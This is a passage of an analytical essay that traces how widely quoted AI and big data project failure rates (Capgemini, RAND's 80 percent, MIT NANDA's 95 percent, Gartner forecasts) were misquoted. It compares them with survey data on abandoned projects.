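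The trail probably goes back further, to the consulting firm Capgemini. BigDATAwire's *Survey Finds Uneven Success With Big Data Rollouts* (2015) describes a survey from November 2014 in which Capgemini Consulting questioned 226 executives about big data. Thirteen percent had moved to full-scale production, and 8 percent were "fully satisfied". One matching number would mean little, since 13 percent could turn up in any survey. Roberts has both numbers, in the same order, with almost the same phrase about satisfaction. Here is what the executives said about their companies:

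| Stage of big data work | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| Full-scale production, with predictions built into operations extensively | 13% |
| Partial production, with predictions built into some operations | 35% |
| Proof of concept | 29% |
| Budgeted, with focus areas chosen | 19% |
| No current plans to invest | 5% |

The shares add up to 101 because of rounding. If this is the source, the 87 percent that "never make it into production" include the 35 percent of companies that were already partly in production and the roughly 24 percent that had not started. Nearly half of the companies were using big data in operations to some extent. The executives did not give a count of projects, and in 2014 they could not have known which work would never reach production.

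Roberts's version also changed the meaning of the 8 percent. In Capgemini's survey it was a share of all respondents, but Roberts made it a share of the leaders whose projects had reached completion. A reader who multiplies it by the completion rate would conclude that about 1 percent of projects both finish and fully satisfy their leaders. Capgemini's executives were pessimistic, but 27 percent of them called their big data work successful.

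After 2019 most writers cited VentureBeat, but the claim kept changing. MV (2020), in *Top 10 Reasons Why 87% of Machine Learning Projects Fail*, wrote that VentureBeat's conference had "predicted" that 87 percent of AI projects would never reach production. The Next Web's *Why 90% of machine learning models never hit the market* (2021) rounded the figure up and changed projects to models. A data scientist can build dozens of models for one project, most of them only for comparison, so a 90 percent discard rate for models would be unremarkable.

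### RAND's 80 percent

RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, published in August 2024, is a 20-page report on interviews with data scientists and engineers in companies and universities about why AI projects fail. The researchers held 65 interviews between August and December 2023, according to IntuitionLabs' *Enterprise AI Deployment Failures and Outcomes in 2026* (2026). The industry findings cover failures that start with leaders, failures that start with technical staff, and problems with data, infrastructure and immature technology.

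None of the chapters measures how often projects fail. Interviews with sixty-five people can explain why projects fail, but they can't be used to estimate the share that do.

The failure rate comes from one RAND sentence, which *AI Apocalypse* quotes correctly: "By some estimates, more than 80 percent of AI projects fail". The words "by some estimates" show that RAND was repeating other people's figures and had not done the counting itself. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware story wrote that RAND's source for the number is "just some op-ed piece", but an online comment is weak evidence for that.

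Most of the press dropped the hedge. *AI Apocalypse* put the quotation under a headline announcing that 80 percent of projects "Crash and Burn". Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* attributed the rate to "research by the RAND Corporation". RAND had compared AI projects with other corporate IT projects, but Tom's Hardware compared them with technology startups, which are whole companies. Notebookcheck reported that "a new study has found" the rate and that the researchers "dug into the data". TechRadar's *Doomed to fail?* added a time limit that is not in RAND's sentence, claiming in its headline that most AI projects flop within 12 months.

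ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* was the most careful about its source, writing "research cited by RAND suggests". But it changed RAND's "more than 80 percent" to "as many as 80%", which turned a minimum into a maximum.

RAND also claims that AI projects fail at twice the rate of other corporate IT projects, but software failure figures have been questioned too. satishgupta, in *How many % of Machine Learning projects "fail"?*, a question on a programmers' forum, recalls that the Standish Group's CHAOS report claimed in 1994 that only 16 percent of software projects succeeded. The post links to a paper questioning the claim and says later CHAOS reports were more nuanced. If 84 percent of software projects did not succeed, an 80 percent failure rate would make AI slightly better than ordinary software, whereas RAND's comparison implies that ordinary IT fails about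 40 percent of the time. Whether AI is unusually risky therefore depends on which software figure one uses, and the figures may rest on different definitions of failure.

The replies to that post show how a single failure rate can hide differences between uses of AI. A public-sector worker in Europe, whose office had tried AI from universities and from IBM, reported that it worked "flawlessly" for recognising images and searching millions of scanned case files, but put the office's failure rate for everything else at "probably 100%".

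### Six ways a figure changes

The same few alterations recur across all of these histories.

| Change | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast becomes a finding | Gartner: 60 percent of projects "will fail" to get past the pilot stage | Lamorena: 60 percent "fail" to |
| Errors become failure | Gartner: "erroneous outcomes" | Kidd: 17 of 20 projects "will fall short" |
| Companies become projects | BigDATAwire: 13 percent of executives report full-scale production | Roberts: 13 percent of projects "reach completion" |
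| "Not yet" becomes "never" | BigDATAwire: 29 percent are at proof of concept | MV: 87 percent "will never make it into production" |
| A cited estimate becomes the citing body's result | RAND: "by some estimates" | Tom's Hardware: "research by the RAND Corporation" |
| A minimum becomes a maximum | RAND: "more than 80 percent" | ITPro: "as many as 80%" |

Nearly all of the changes make the news sound worse or the evidence look firmer. Nobody had to lie for this to happen, because each writer shortened a sentence slightly and the next often worked from the shortened version, as Kidd did with the news stories and The Next Web did with VentureBeat. Commercial interests probably also matter, since an alarming failure rate is a good opening for an article that goes on to offer help. BMC and Microsoft sell software to the managers who read these articles, Axryd runs a data science training centre,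 and Asay has held executive posts at big data companies.

Gartner's 2025 forecast that companies will cancel more than 40 percent of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 may well be misinterpreted too. In the comments under *Why do AI Projects Fail?*, the consultant Paul Boudreau hoped it would not turn into "another misinterpreted story" in which people ask why 40 percent of such projects fail.

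### The 2,400 projects and the $547 billion

By 2026, RAND's 80 percent figure had become 80.3 percent. James Whitfield attributes the newer figure to a 2025 RAND analysis. MyBusinessFuture's *80% AI Failure Rate* (2026), published in a German magazine for mid-sized companies, describes that analysis as a "meta-analysis", a statistical pooling of earlier results, covering 65 enterprise AI initiatives. It reports that companies abandoned 33.8 percent of the initiatives before production, 28.4 percent went live but did not deliver the expected value, and 18.1 percent never recouped their costs.

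RAND interviewed 65 people, not 65 projects. The percentages wouldn't fit 65 projects either, since 52 failures would be 80.0 percent and 53 would be 81.5, and neither gives 80.3. MyBusinessFuture also writes that Gartner "confirmed" the rate in April 2026, but the Gartner figures it reports are that one in five AI projects in IT infrastructure fails outright and 28 percent deliver the promised return. The remaining half or so count as failures only if anything short of the promised return is a failure.

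Another version attributes an analysis of 2,400 projects to RAND, which appears to have published no such study. Sneider (2026), in *The AI Failure Pattern Library*, credits the figure to Pertama Partners, a consulting firm that reportedly followed 2,400 corporate AI initiatives for 12 months. *Confronting the tension* describes Pertama's February 2026 publication as a synthesis of those initiatives and work by RAND, MIT, McKinsey, Deloitte and Gartner. Because the publication mentions both RAND and the 2,400 initiatives, a hurried reader could easily attribute the sample to RAND.

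Pertama's own numbers also deserve caution. *Confronting the tension* suggests that part of the data may come from the firm's own clients, who would not be a random sample of companies. Sneider reports a success rate of 68 percent for projects that keep an executive sponsor and 11 percent for those that lose one, and calls this a 4.1-fold improvement, but the ratio is about six. For projects with and without a formal check of their data, Sneider reports success rates of 47 and 14 percent and a factor of 2.6, but the ratio is about 3.4. At least one number in each set must be wrong or measure something else.

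The dollar figures may come from the same source. Innovation Vista's *Why Most AI Projects are Failing, and How to Beat Those Odds* repeats the 68 and 11 percent figures and the 47 and 14 percent figures without naming Pertama. It also puts global AI spending at $684 billion in 2025 and refers to "$547 billion in failed AI investment", with no source for either amount. Whitfield gives the same two amounts, but describes the $684 billion as what enterprises invested in AI initiatives and the $547 billion as the part that "produced no documented return". Whitfield's $547 billion would therefore include spending by a company that never measured its return, even if the system was paying for itself.

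The $547 billion figure appears to come from applying the 80 percent estimate that RAND had borrowed to total spending of $684 billion, which gives $547.2 billion. This works only if failed projects cost as much, on average, as successful ones, and they usually cost less because costs rise at each stage. The insurer with ten proofs of concept spent $500,000 on trials, including $380,000 on the nine ideas that never reached production. If the tenth cost another $1 million to build, the failure rate was 90 percent by number of projects and 25 percent by spending.

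## The report behind the 95 percent failure figure

Unlike the 85 and 87 percent figures, the claim that 95 percent of corporate generative AI pilots fail can be traced to a document with a stated method, a chart and a list of interview questions. However, the claim does not match what that document reports. In *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) described research they did between January and June of that year for Project NANDA, an MIT group that designs ways for AI agents to find and work with each other. They labelled their findings preliminary.

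### What the researchers did

The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 AI initiatives that companies had made public. They asked executives about budgets, suppliers and results, and asked managers and users how the tools fitted their work. They did not name the organizations, which is normal for interviews of this kind, but they also gave no breakdown by size, country or industry, and did not explain how they chose the initiatives.

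A corporate lawyer told the researchers that her firm had spent $50,000 on contract analysis software, but that she kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting because the specialist tool produced rigid summaries. She would not rely on ChatGPT for sensitive contracts, though, because it did not retain clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes. From complaints like hers, Challapally and colleagues concluded that most corporate AI tools stall because they do not learn from use. Their 52 interviews can support that as a hypothesis but, like RAND's 65, cannot show how common the problem is.

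### Eighty firms without a pilot

The 95 percent figure could only have come from one chart in the report, which shows how far organizations had got with two kinds of generative AI.

| Type of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Task-specific tools, built or bought for one business process | 60% | 20% | 5% |

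In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, published by the research firm Futuriom, Raynovich complained that the 5 percent could be a share of the whole sample, of the firms that investigated such tools, or of the firms that ran a pilot. The text around the chart makes the answer fairly clear. Challapally and colleagues report that about 83 percent of chatbot pilots led to implementation, which is roughly the chart's 40 percent for implementation divided by its 50 percent for pilots. The exact answer is 80, so they probably rounded the numbers on the chart. That division makes sense only if both percentages are shares of the same group, which must be all the organizations.

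Out of 100 organizations, 40 never investigated a task-specific tool, 40 investigated one but didn't run a pilot, 15 ran a pilot that fell short of the researchers' standard of success, and 5 succeeded. The 95 percent therefore includes 80 organizations that never ran a pilot. Of the 20 that did, a quarter succeeded. Challapally and colleagues published the equivalent rate for chatbots but not this one.

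Both the 5 percent and the quarter are very uncertain. The researchers call the chart's figures "directionally accurate based on individual interviews" and warn that sample sizes vary by category. If the base was all 52 organizations, 5 percent is two or three of them. For three successes in a random sample of 52, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 1 to 16 percent.

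The one-quarter success rate is even less certain, because it is based on only ten or eleven firms, 20 percent of the 52. Three successes out of ten give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 percent. Even these wide ranges assume random selection, and Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that organizations willing to discuss their AI problems may differ from those that declined.

The chart also counts firms rather than pilots. If ten firms each ran five pilots, and three of those firms had one success apiece, 30 percent of the firms would have succeeded but only 6 percent of the pilots. About 95 percent of the pilots could therefore have failed, as the headlines claimed, but the chart cannot show whether they did.

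### What counted as success

In a note under the chart, Challapally and colleagues define a successfully implemented tool as one that users or executives described as "causing a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L [profit-and-loss] impact". The appendix instead defines success as "deployment beyond pilot phase with measurable KPIs", the indicators a company uses to track results. An AI system that a complaints department uses every day to answer letters slightly faster would meet the appendix definition, but it would meet the chart's definition only if users or executives described the gain as marked and sustained.

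The study's timing also made it harder for a pilot to count as a success. The researchers measured returns six months after each pilot and finished their work in June 2025, so a pilot had to end by December 2024 to qualify. They also found that large companies took nine months or longer to move from pilot to full implementation. They acknowledge that six months may be too short for complex systems and may understate the success rate.

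The rest of the document contains several versions of the 5 percent, each with a different meaning.

| Place in the document | Group counted | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence of the summary | Organizations | 95% "are getting zero return" |
| Same paragraph | Integrated AI pilots | 5% are "extracting millions in value", and most of the rest have no measurable effect on profit and loss |
| Section on pilots | Custom enterprise AI tools | 5% "reach production" |
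| Chart and its note | Organizations | 5% report a marked and sustained gain in productivity, profit or both |
| List of myths about AI | Enterprises | 5% have AI tools "integrated in workflows at scale" |

These claims are not interchangeable. A system can reach production and still lose money, or it can save a department hours of work that nobody traces to the accounts. One head of procurement at a large drug company asked the researchers how to measure the value of a tool that helped the team work faster. Even if the company saw no measurable effect on profit, it would be wrong to conclude that the tool had no return.

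"Zero return" is the strongest claim and has the least support. The researchers' own chart shows that 40 percent of organizations had successfully implemented general chatbots. Challapally and colleagues set chatbots aside because they mainly improve individual productivity, not profit, yet they count a task-specific tool as a success if it markedly improves productivity. Applying the same rule to chatbots would leave at most 60 percent of organizations without a return.

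Other numbers in the report conflict. The researchers asked executives to divide an imaginary $100 of AI spending among departments, and the share for sales and marketing is about 70 percent in one passage and about 50 percent in others. They also report that about 67 percent of tools bought from outside partners reached deployment, against 33 percent of tools that companies built themselves. If a third of the in-house tools reached deployment, the share of custom tools that reach production cannot be 5 percent.

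The table for that comparison also labels its column "% of Deployments", which would make 66 and 33 shares of the successful projects, not success rates. Three successful firms, two that bought their tool and one that built it, would give almost exactly the same split. This explanation is a guess, but nothing in the document rules it out.

### From Fortune to the research papers of 2026

The figure became famous on 18 August 2025, when Estrada (2025) wrote in *MIT report*, in a Fortune newsletter, that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Estrada used the version of the figure that counts pilots and added a test that Challapally and colleagues had not used, writing that about 5 percent of pilot programmes "achieve rapid revenue acceleration".

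Estrada also gave the sample as 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees, but the document lists 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. The figure of 150 is close to the number of leaders surveyed, but nothing in the document matches 350. Estrada had interviewed Challapally, so the numbers may have come from that conversation or from another draft. In mid-2026 the online story still gave both figures.

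Estrada's third error was to write that in-house tools succeed "only one-third as often" as bought ones, which would be about 22 percent of the time. In the document, they succeed about a third of the time, which is half as often as bought ones. Three days later Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, another Fortune newsletter, repeated the 150 and 350 figures and the "one-third as often" claim. Kahn probably relied on Estrada's story for all three.

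On 19 August, Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) used the other version, that 95 percent of organizations see no return. Fortune (2025) reported a much more positive finding the same day, but it did not displace the 95 percent figure. Workers at more than 90 percent of the companies were using personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, although only 40 percent of companies had bought an official subscription.

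Few readers could check any of this at first. In a LinkedIn post titled *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, Wharton business school professor Werbach (2025) describes looking for the file on Project NANDA's website that week and finding a form to fill in. Werbach submitted it, received nothing, and eventually found the document attached to somebody else's post. According to the Internet Archive, an MIT website carried the document from 18 August to 16 September, but the project's own page was the obvious place to look, and the headline had spread by then.

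News stories were still leading with the figure a year later. In July 2026, James (2026) applied it to pilots in *An MIT study found 95 percent of corporate generative AI pilots delivered*. The next day, Darth Sahara (2026) applied it to companies in *ИИ принёс бизнесу меньше денег, чем ожидали* ("AI brought business less money than expected"). On 2 November, Blake (2026) also applied it to pilots in *Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time*. James and Blake both treated it as an MIT finding, though Darth Sahara's summary called the report preliminary.

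Academic papers also repeated the errors. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) lists the study in a table of evidence with "150 interviews; ~350 surveys" and the finding that about 95 percent of pilots have no measurable effect on profit. Costa, who works at the IT services company HCLTech, presents a model in which AI projects must pass six stages, from choosing a model to realizing value. He argues that moderate losses at each stage are enough to produce the tiny share of projects that succeed in field research.

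The stopping rates in the model depend on what share of projects survive. If every stage stops the same proportion of the projects that reach it, that proportion must be about 39 percent to leave 5 percent at the end, but only about 21 percent to leave 25 percent. Costa describes the rates at each stage as illustrative, and the model's agreement with a misreported figure is not evidence for it.

Álvarez-Teleña and Díez-Fernández (2026), in *The Three-Ring Architecture*, changed the claim again. They write that about 95 percent of enterprise AI initiatives "fail to reach production" across "multiple independent assessments", but cite only the MIT document for it. They also treat the stability of the rate over two waves of AI as significant in itself, though a single six-month study cannot show that a rate was stable. They attribute the failures to a missing layer of software for coordinating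 AI systems, a kind of software that their own company, SciTheWorld, develops.

### The critics, and the researchers' interest in agents

Werbach read the document several times and could not work out where the 95 percent came from. He noted that the researchers had asked executives whether they had seen a measurable return from any generative AI, and argued that if 95 percent had answered no, the document would surely have reported it. He called on Project NANDA to release its data or retract the report. A year later, Zava (2026) tried to rebuild the figure in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up* and concluded that it "cannot be reconstructed at all". That is true of the "zero return" claim, but the chart does show the 5 percent figure for task-specific tools.

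Raynovich shares Werbach's view of the data and offers as a better guide a database of more than 130 case studies of companies, all of which reported gains from AI. Raynovich admits that the collection favours successes, but argues that 95 percent of companies cannot be failing if some of the largest are doing well. However, 130 successes are compatible with a very high failure rate among many thousands of companies. Raynovich also objects that the researchers found no gains from AI in energy and materials. That sector scored zero for market disruption, which includes things like new business models and changes in market share, so the score does not rule out savings.

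Wiblin (2026) made the most thorough case against the headline in a podcast episode recorded that February. He compared it to claiming that 95 percent of people on a dating app have failing marriages when 80 percent have never been on a date. He also pointed out that, by the researchers' standard, projects that broke even or were on course to make a profit the following year were failures. He argued that a success rate of a quarter was impressive for pilots using 2024 AI models.

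Wiblin goes too far in places. He describes the quarter as custom applications that "rapidly turn a profit", though the researchers also accepted gains in productivity, and relied on what users or executives told them. The written summary of the episode has over 90 percent of *staff* using chatbots regularly, where the document's text has workers at over 90 percent of *companies*. The researchers share the blame for that one, since they labelled a bar on their own chart "Employees who use LLMs regularly, 90%". (LLMs are large language models.)

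The researchers also had a professional interest in the report's conclusions. Wiblin says that Ramesh Raskar, an MIT professor, and Pradyumna Chari, a postdoctoral researcher, were working on systems for AI agents. Aditya Challapally worked on agents at Microsoft, and Chris Pease had founded a start-up developing them. The report concludes that companies need tools with memory that learn from use, that agents provide this, and that frameworks "like NANDA" will help decide which suppliers succeed. It warns that the time for choosing is quickly running out. Chari, the only reviewer named in the report, is also listed on its cover as an author.

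Challapally and colleagues conclude that AI tools' failure to learn is the core barrier and that model quality does not seem to drive the divide, but their evidence is mixed. When they asked people to rate the obstacles to wider use of AI, resistance to new tools came first and the quality of the models' output came second. Users did complain about tools that fail to learn, but a tool that learns would not necessarily help employees who do not want a new tool.

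### What can be said for the report

Kahn raised the conflict of interest within days and found "no indication" that NANDA had skewed its results. This is weak evidence, because Kahn had not seen the interview data and was using the wrong sample size. There are better reasons to think the researchers acted in good faith. They published their definitions and interview questions, acknowledged that companies willing to talk about AI might be unusual, and warned that other differences between firms that buy tools and firms that build them may explain the gap in success. Werbach guessed that they had done their best without fully appreciating academic standards, and Wiblin accepted that they believed in what they were building.

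Kahn also pointed out that earlier surveys had found many stalled pilots without upsetting the stock market. He cited a 2023 Capgemini finding that 88 percent of AI pilots failed to reach production, and S&P Global's data on abandoned projects. These results support the view that many pilots never reach production, but not that the money was wasted, because the surveys didn't measure what the companies earned.

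More recent surveys have the same problem with denominators. The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) reported on the consultancy Deloitte's poll of more than 3,000 executives. Blake cites the same Deloitte report but applies the 25 percent to organizations instead of pilots.

The report's broad finding, that people use AI widely but companies struggle to find the benefit in their accounts, has held up better than its 95 percent figure. In the consulting firm McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use of AI in at least one business function, but McKinsey describes most organizations as still trying to turn individual productivity into financial impact. BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025) noted that even critics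 of the report admitted that returns had been slower than companies expected. Neither source gives a reason to prefer 95 percent to a figure such as 70 or 80 percent.

### MIT's response

MIT has since distanced itself from the document. In late 2025 Tod Machover, faculty director of the MIT Media Lab, where Raskar and Chari worked, described it as a preliminary piece by individual researchers who had posted it briefly to invite feedback. That December Kimberly Allen, MIT's director of media relations, called it "unpublished, non-peer-reviewed work" and said that, as far as MIT knew, nobody had submitted it for peer review. Sukhareva, who writes the newsletter *AI Realist*, had already pointed out that the document was marked "preliminary".

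The researchers do not appear to have published a later edition, a reply to their critics or the data Werbach asked for. The answers to two of their interview questions would be especially useful. They asked executives how many generative AI pilots their organization had launched since January 2024, and how many of those it had deployed at scale. Adding up the answers would show what share of the pilots in the sample had been deployed at scale, which is much closer to the figure Fortune's headline purported to give.

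## Surveys of abandoned and completed AI projects

Project NANDA never published its totals of pilots launched and deployed, but other organizations have asked many more companies similar questions. Their answers can be used to roughly grade three Gartner forecasts of how many AI projects companies would abandon by the end of 2025, 2026 and 2027, respectively.

### Thirty percent by the end of 2025

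On 29 July 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that companies would abandon at least 30 percent of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025 because of poor data quality, inadequate risk controls, rising costs or unclear business value. Gartner gave no source for the 30 percent. The only survey in the press release, of 822 business leaders in late 2023, had favorable results, with average reported gains of 15.8 percent in revenue and 22.6 percent in productivity.

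The forecast is clearer than most because it specifies an event, a group and a deadline, but the phrase "after proof of concept" is somewhat ambiguous. If a bank abandons a chatbot halfway through the trial, a strict reader would not count it, because the proof of concept never finished.

Gartner has since published a higher figure. In *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail*, an undated web page, it "finds" that by the end of last year companies had abandoned at least 50 percent of generative AI projects after proof of concept. If "last year" means 2025, the year of the forecast's deadline, Gartner wrote the page in 2026.

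Gartner's 50 percent figure reads more like a revised forecast in the past tense than a count of abandoned projects. Gartner lists the same four causes as in July 2024, in the same words and order, which would be unlikely if a study had asked why each project ended. It also gives the figure as "at least" 50 percent, although people who have counted something usually know the number. Gartner does mention analysing "hundreds of GenAI implementations", but only to identify the main reasons for abandonment, and it does not explain how it chose the implementations or how many had ended. That analysis also produced a fifth cause, poor change management, meaning too little effort to help staff adapt to a new tool.

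### What S&P Global measured

The best independent evidence comes from an online survey by 451 Research, S&P Global's technology research group. *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) reports the findings. The survey ran from 21 October to 25 November 2024 and covered 1,006 mid-level and senior professionals in North America and Europe. Respondents whose companies had AI in production or proof of concept estimated what percentage of their AI projects in proof of concept "are abandoned before production". The average estimate was 46 percent. Forty-two percent of companies had abandoned most of their initiatives, up from 17 percent a year earlier.

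Neither number is the share of projects that companies abandoned, which is what Gartner forecast. Three invented companies show the difference.

| Company | Proofs of concept | Scrapped | Share scrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| B | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| C | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The average company here scrapped 57 percent of its proofs of concept, and one of the three scrapped most of them. Together, the three companies scrapped only 36 of 112 projects, or 32 percent. S&P Global's 46 percent would overstate the share of all projects scrapped if companies with many trials scrap a smaller proportion of them, and understate it if they scrap a larger one. S&P Global's question also covered every kind of AI, while Gartner's forecast was about generative AI alone.

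The jump from 17 to 42 percent is far too big to be sampling error, which is about four points for a difference between two surveys of this size. But it may exaggerate how much companies changed. A respondent who guessed 45 percent one year and 55 percent the next would cross the "most" threshold after a rise of only ten points.

S&P Global attributes the rise to companies rushing out generative AI, but its own data only weakly supports this. Companies with high failure rates considered fewer factors when choosing projects (4.2 on average, against 4.9) and were less likely to check whether the data was available (42 percent against 54). But failure rates had no apparent link to whether companies considered how quickly they could deliver a project. This doesn't rule out haste, since a company can feel rushed without listing speed as a criterion.

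Many writers have misdated these results. *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes* (Johnston, 2025) published them on 13 January 2025. S&P Global (2025) issued them again on 30 May, and the longer report is dated 27 October 2025, although its text still includes the phrase "As we enter 2025". CIO Dive (2025) reported that more enterprises had reported failures "this year compared to 2024". *The Failed Experimenter Recovery Playbook*, an online guide, dates the fieldwork to March 2025 and compares 42 percent in 2025 with 17 percent in 2024. The correct comparison is between late 2024 and late 2023, and Spanforge's *Failure Funnel* is one of the few secondary accounts to give the right months for the later survey. The misdating makes the later survey look like a final test of Gartner's prediction, although it was conducted thirteen months before the deadline.

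### The 2026 edition and a grade

The next edition of the survey came out in January 2026. In the podcast *Agentic AI Use Cases*, Hanselman and Johnston (2026) said that many projects stay in limited deployment, although respondents saw most projects as delivering value. According to an S&P Global (2026) article on the energy industry, respondents across all industries classed 26 percent of AI initiatives as terminated. Utilities and oil and gas companies had terminated 34 percent of theirs, and 37 percent were running and delivering value.

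The abandonment figures of 46 and 26 percent aren't directly comparable because they come from different questions. The earlier question covered proofs of concept that ended before production, with no time limit. The later one covered the current state of initiatives, which in the energy figures means those begun in the previous 12 months. Some of these may have started only weeks before the survey and had little time to fail.

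The energy figures allow a rough correction. Companies had terminated 34 percent of projects and deployed 37 percent. If the remaining 29 percent were all still under way, companies had terminated 34 of every 71 projects with a settled outcome, or 48 percent. Nine of those 34 were systems that companies switched off after deployment. Counting only projects abandoned before deployment gives 25 of 71, or 35 percent. If the wider survey had a similar share of unsettled projects, its 26 percent would become about 37 percent, including systems switched off after deployment.

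Gartner's forecast probably came true. The 26 percent estimate is below 30 percent only because it includes young projects, and the other estimates are above 30 percent, though none of them is for generative AI projects alone.

The forecast was correct, but it was not bold and is weak evidence of Gartner's foresight. Gartner had predicted a 60 percent failure rate for big data projects in 2015, and Laney and Jain had expected 80 percent of certain life science trials to stop short of production. Johnston did call the late 2024 jump a departure from a "previous downward trend", so an analyst who relied on 451 Research's earlier surveys might have hesitated to predict 30 percent. But the 30 percent was only a minimum, and within four months of the forecast the average company in the survey was at 46 percent.

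### Why surveys give anything from 18 to 81 percent

In late 2025 Gartner surveyed 782 managers of corporate IT infrastructure and operations. According to PC Gamer's *Research suggests AI infrastructure projects are worth the investment less than 30%*, one in five AI projects in this area failed, while 57 percent of the managers reported at least one failure. These figures can be consistent because a manager may have several projects. If each project independently has a 20 percent chance of failing, a manager with four projects has a 59 percent chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.8⁴).

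These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that 85 percent of AI projects fail. Only 28 percent of the infrastructure projects delivered the full promised return, but counting all the others as failures would still give a rate of 72 percent. If 85 percent failed outright, managers who report 20 percent would have to overlook or conceal about three in every four failures. People do judge their own projects kindly, but probably not to that extent. Infrastructure projects may also succeed more often than other AI projects, because the staff who install the AI often use it themselves. S&P Global's 46 percent covers more kinds of work and is also far below 85, though some of the projects that reached production will have failed afterwards.

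Companies that sell software for AI projects also run surveys. One of the latest is reported in SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026), a press release of 17 November from a firm that sells tools for connecting business systems. The release attributes the abandonment to unclear business value, a phrase that Gartner used in 2024 and 2025. A day later, Hale (2026) wrote in *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'*, on TechRadar, that over half of firms had abandoned "AI projects" over unclear goals. The timing suggests that Hale meant the same survey. If so, the article applied a finding about agentic AI projects to AI projects in general.

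SnapLogic's 54 percent is a share of enterprises, so a company that dropped one agent and kept ten would presumably count. Surveys that ask broader questions report higher figures. Transcend's *The hidden force behind every stalled AI initiative*, a survey of more than 220 senior IT leaders, found that 81 percent of enterprises had delayed, scaled back or abandoned at least one initiative in the past 12 months, a definition that includes projects finished two weeks late. At the low end, *AI Rollback* (2026) reported that 18 percent of organizations had abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives, according to the firm CambrianEdge.ai. IT Brief covered a survey of medium and large organizations in which 35 percent reported project failures and 43 percent said that projects were stuck in pilot.

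| Source | What the percentage counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Rollback* | Organizations that abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives | 18% |
| PC Gamer | Infrastructure AI projects that failed | 20% |
| S&P Global, 2026 edition | AI initiatives that companies terminated | 26% |
| IT Brief | Organizations reporting project failures | 35% |
| S&P Global, 2025 edition | Companies that abandoned most of their AI initiatives | 42% |
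| S&P Global, 2025 edition | Proofs of concept scrapped at the average company | 46% |
| SnapLogic | Enterprises that abandoned agentic AI projects | 54% |
| PC Gamer | Infrastructure managers with at least one failure | 57% |
| Transcend | Enterprises that delayed, scaled back or abandoned at least one initiative | 81% |

Differences in wording do not fully explain why the surveys disagree. CambrianEdge.ai and SnapLogic both counted organizations that had abandoned something, yet their figures are 36 points apart, and the higher figure covers only agents while the lower one covers all AI. The two firms must have reached very different respondents or asked in very different ways.

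The vendors' findings also reflect their interests. Transcend, which sells software for managing customer data and consent, reports that problems with data and consent hold projects back. *'AI Accountability' tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools* (2026), from the automation software company Jitterbit, reports that 78 percent of AI projects were delivering real business value. Jitterbit (2026) says it commissioned the survey because of conflicting accounts, including MIT's 95 percent figure and Gartner's forecast for agents. These interests don't make the answers false, but a company is unlikely to pay for and publicize a survey showing that its customers don't need its product.

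### Sixty percent of projects without AI-ready data

In February 2025, Gartner predicted that organizations would abandon 60 percent of AI projects "unsupported by AI-ready data" through 2026, as Sneider's *AI Failure Pattern Library* words the forecast. That period ends within weeks, and no survey appears to have collected the data needed to check the forecast. Such a survey would have to sort projects by whether their data was AI-ready at the start and then follow both groups.

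"AI-ready" has no fixed meaning either. Sneider cites a survey in which 7 percent of enterprises called their data completely ready for AI. In Fivetran's *The 2026 agentic AI readiness index* (2026), a survey of 400 data leaders, 15 percent of enterprises had the data foundation to run agentic AI securely and effectively at scale. Fivetran sells software that moves data between systems, so it has a reason to define readiness strictly.

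These shares allow a rough test of Gartner's 60 percent figure. If 85 to 93 percent of AI projects lack ready data, in line with the two surveys, and companies abandon 60 percent of those, they abandon 51 to 56 percent of all AI projects even if every project with ready data survives. That is above the 46 percent in S&P Global's 2025 edition and about twice the 26 percent in its 2026 edition. Gartner's figure therefore looks too high on this broad definition of unready data. It is quite possible if the definition covers only projects with badly broken data, but nobody has counted those projects.

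Most of the evidence that people cite for the forecast concerns a different question. Sneider writes that data quality problems are present in 71 percent of AI project failures. Showing that bad data causes failure would also require knowing how often successful projects have the same problems. If that rate were also 71 percent, the figure for failures would not be evidence that bad data is a danger. The reasoning may also be circular, since managers may decide that the data was unready only after the project fails.

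Williams (2025), in *Data readiness issues lead to half of enterprise AI projects failing*, reported on an earlier Fivetran survey of 401 data professionals. Forty-two percent of enterprises said that more than half of their AI projects had suffered delays, underperformance or failure. The headline describes this as half of all projects failing, although a delayed project may still succeed. The figure is easy to confuse with S&P Global's 42 percent, which is the share of companies that had abandoned most of their AI projects.

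The forecast should stay ungraded when the year ends because Gartner failed to define "AI-ready" in a way that outsiders can apply. Gartner should not be able to cite a general survey of abandoned projects later as proof that it was right.

### Forty percent of agentic projects

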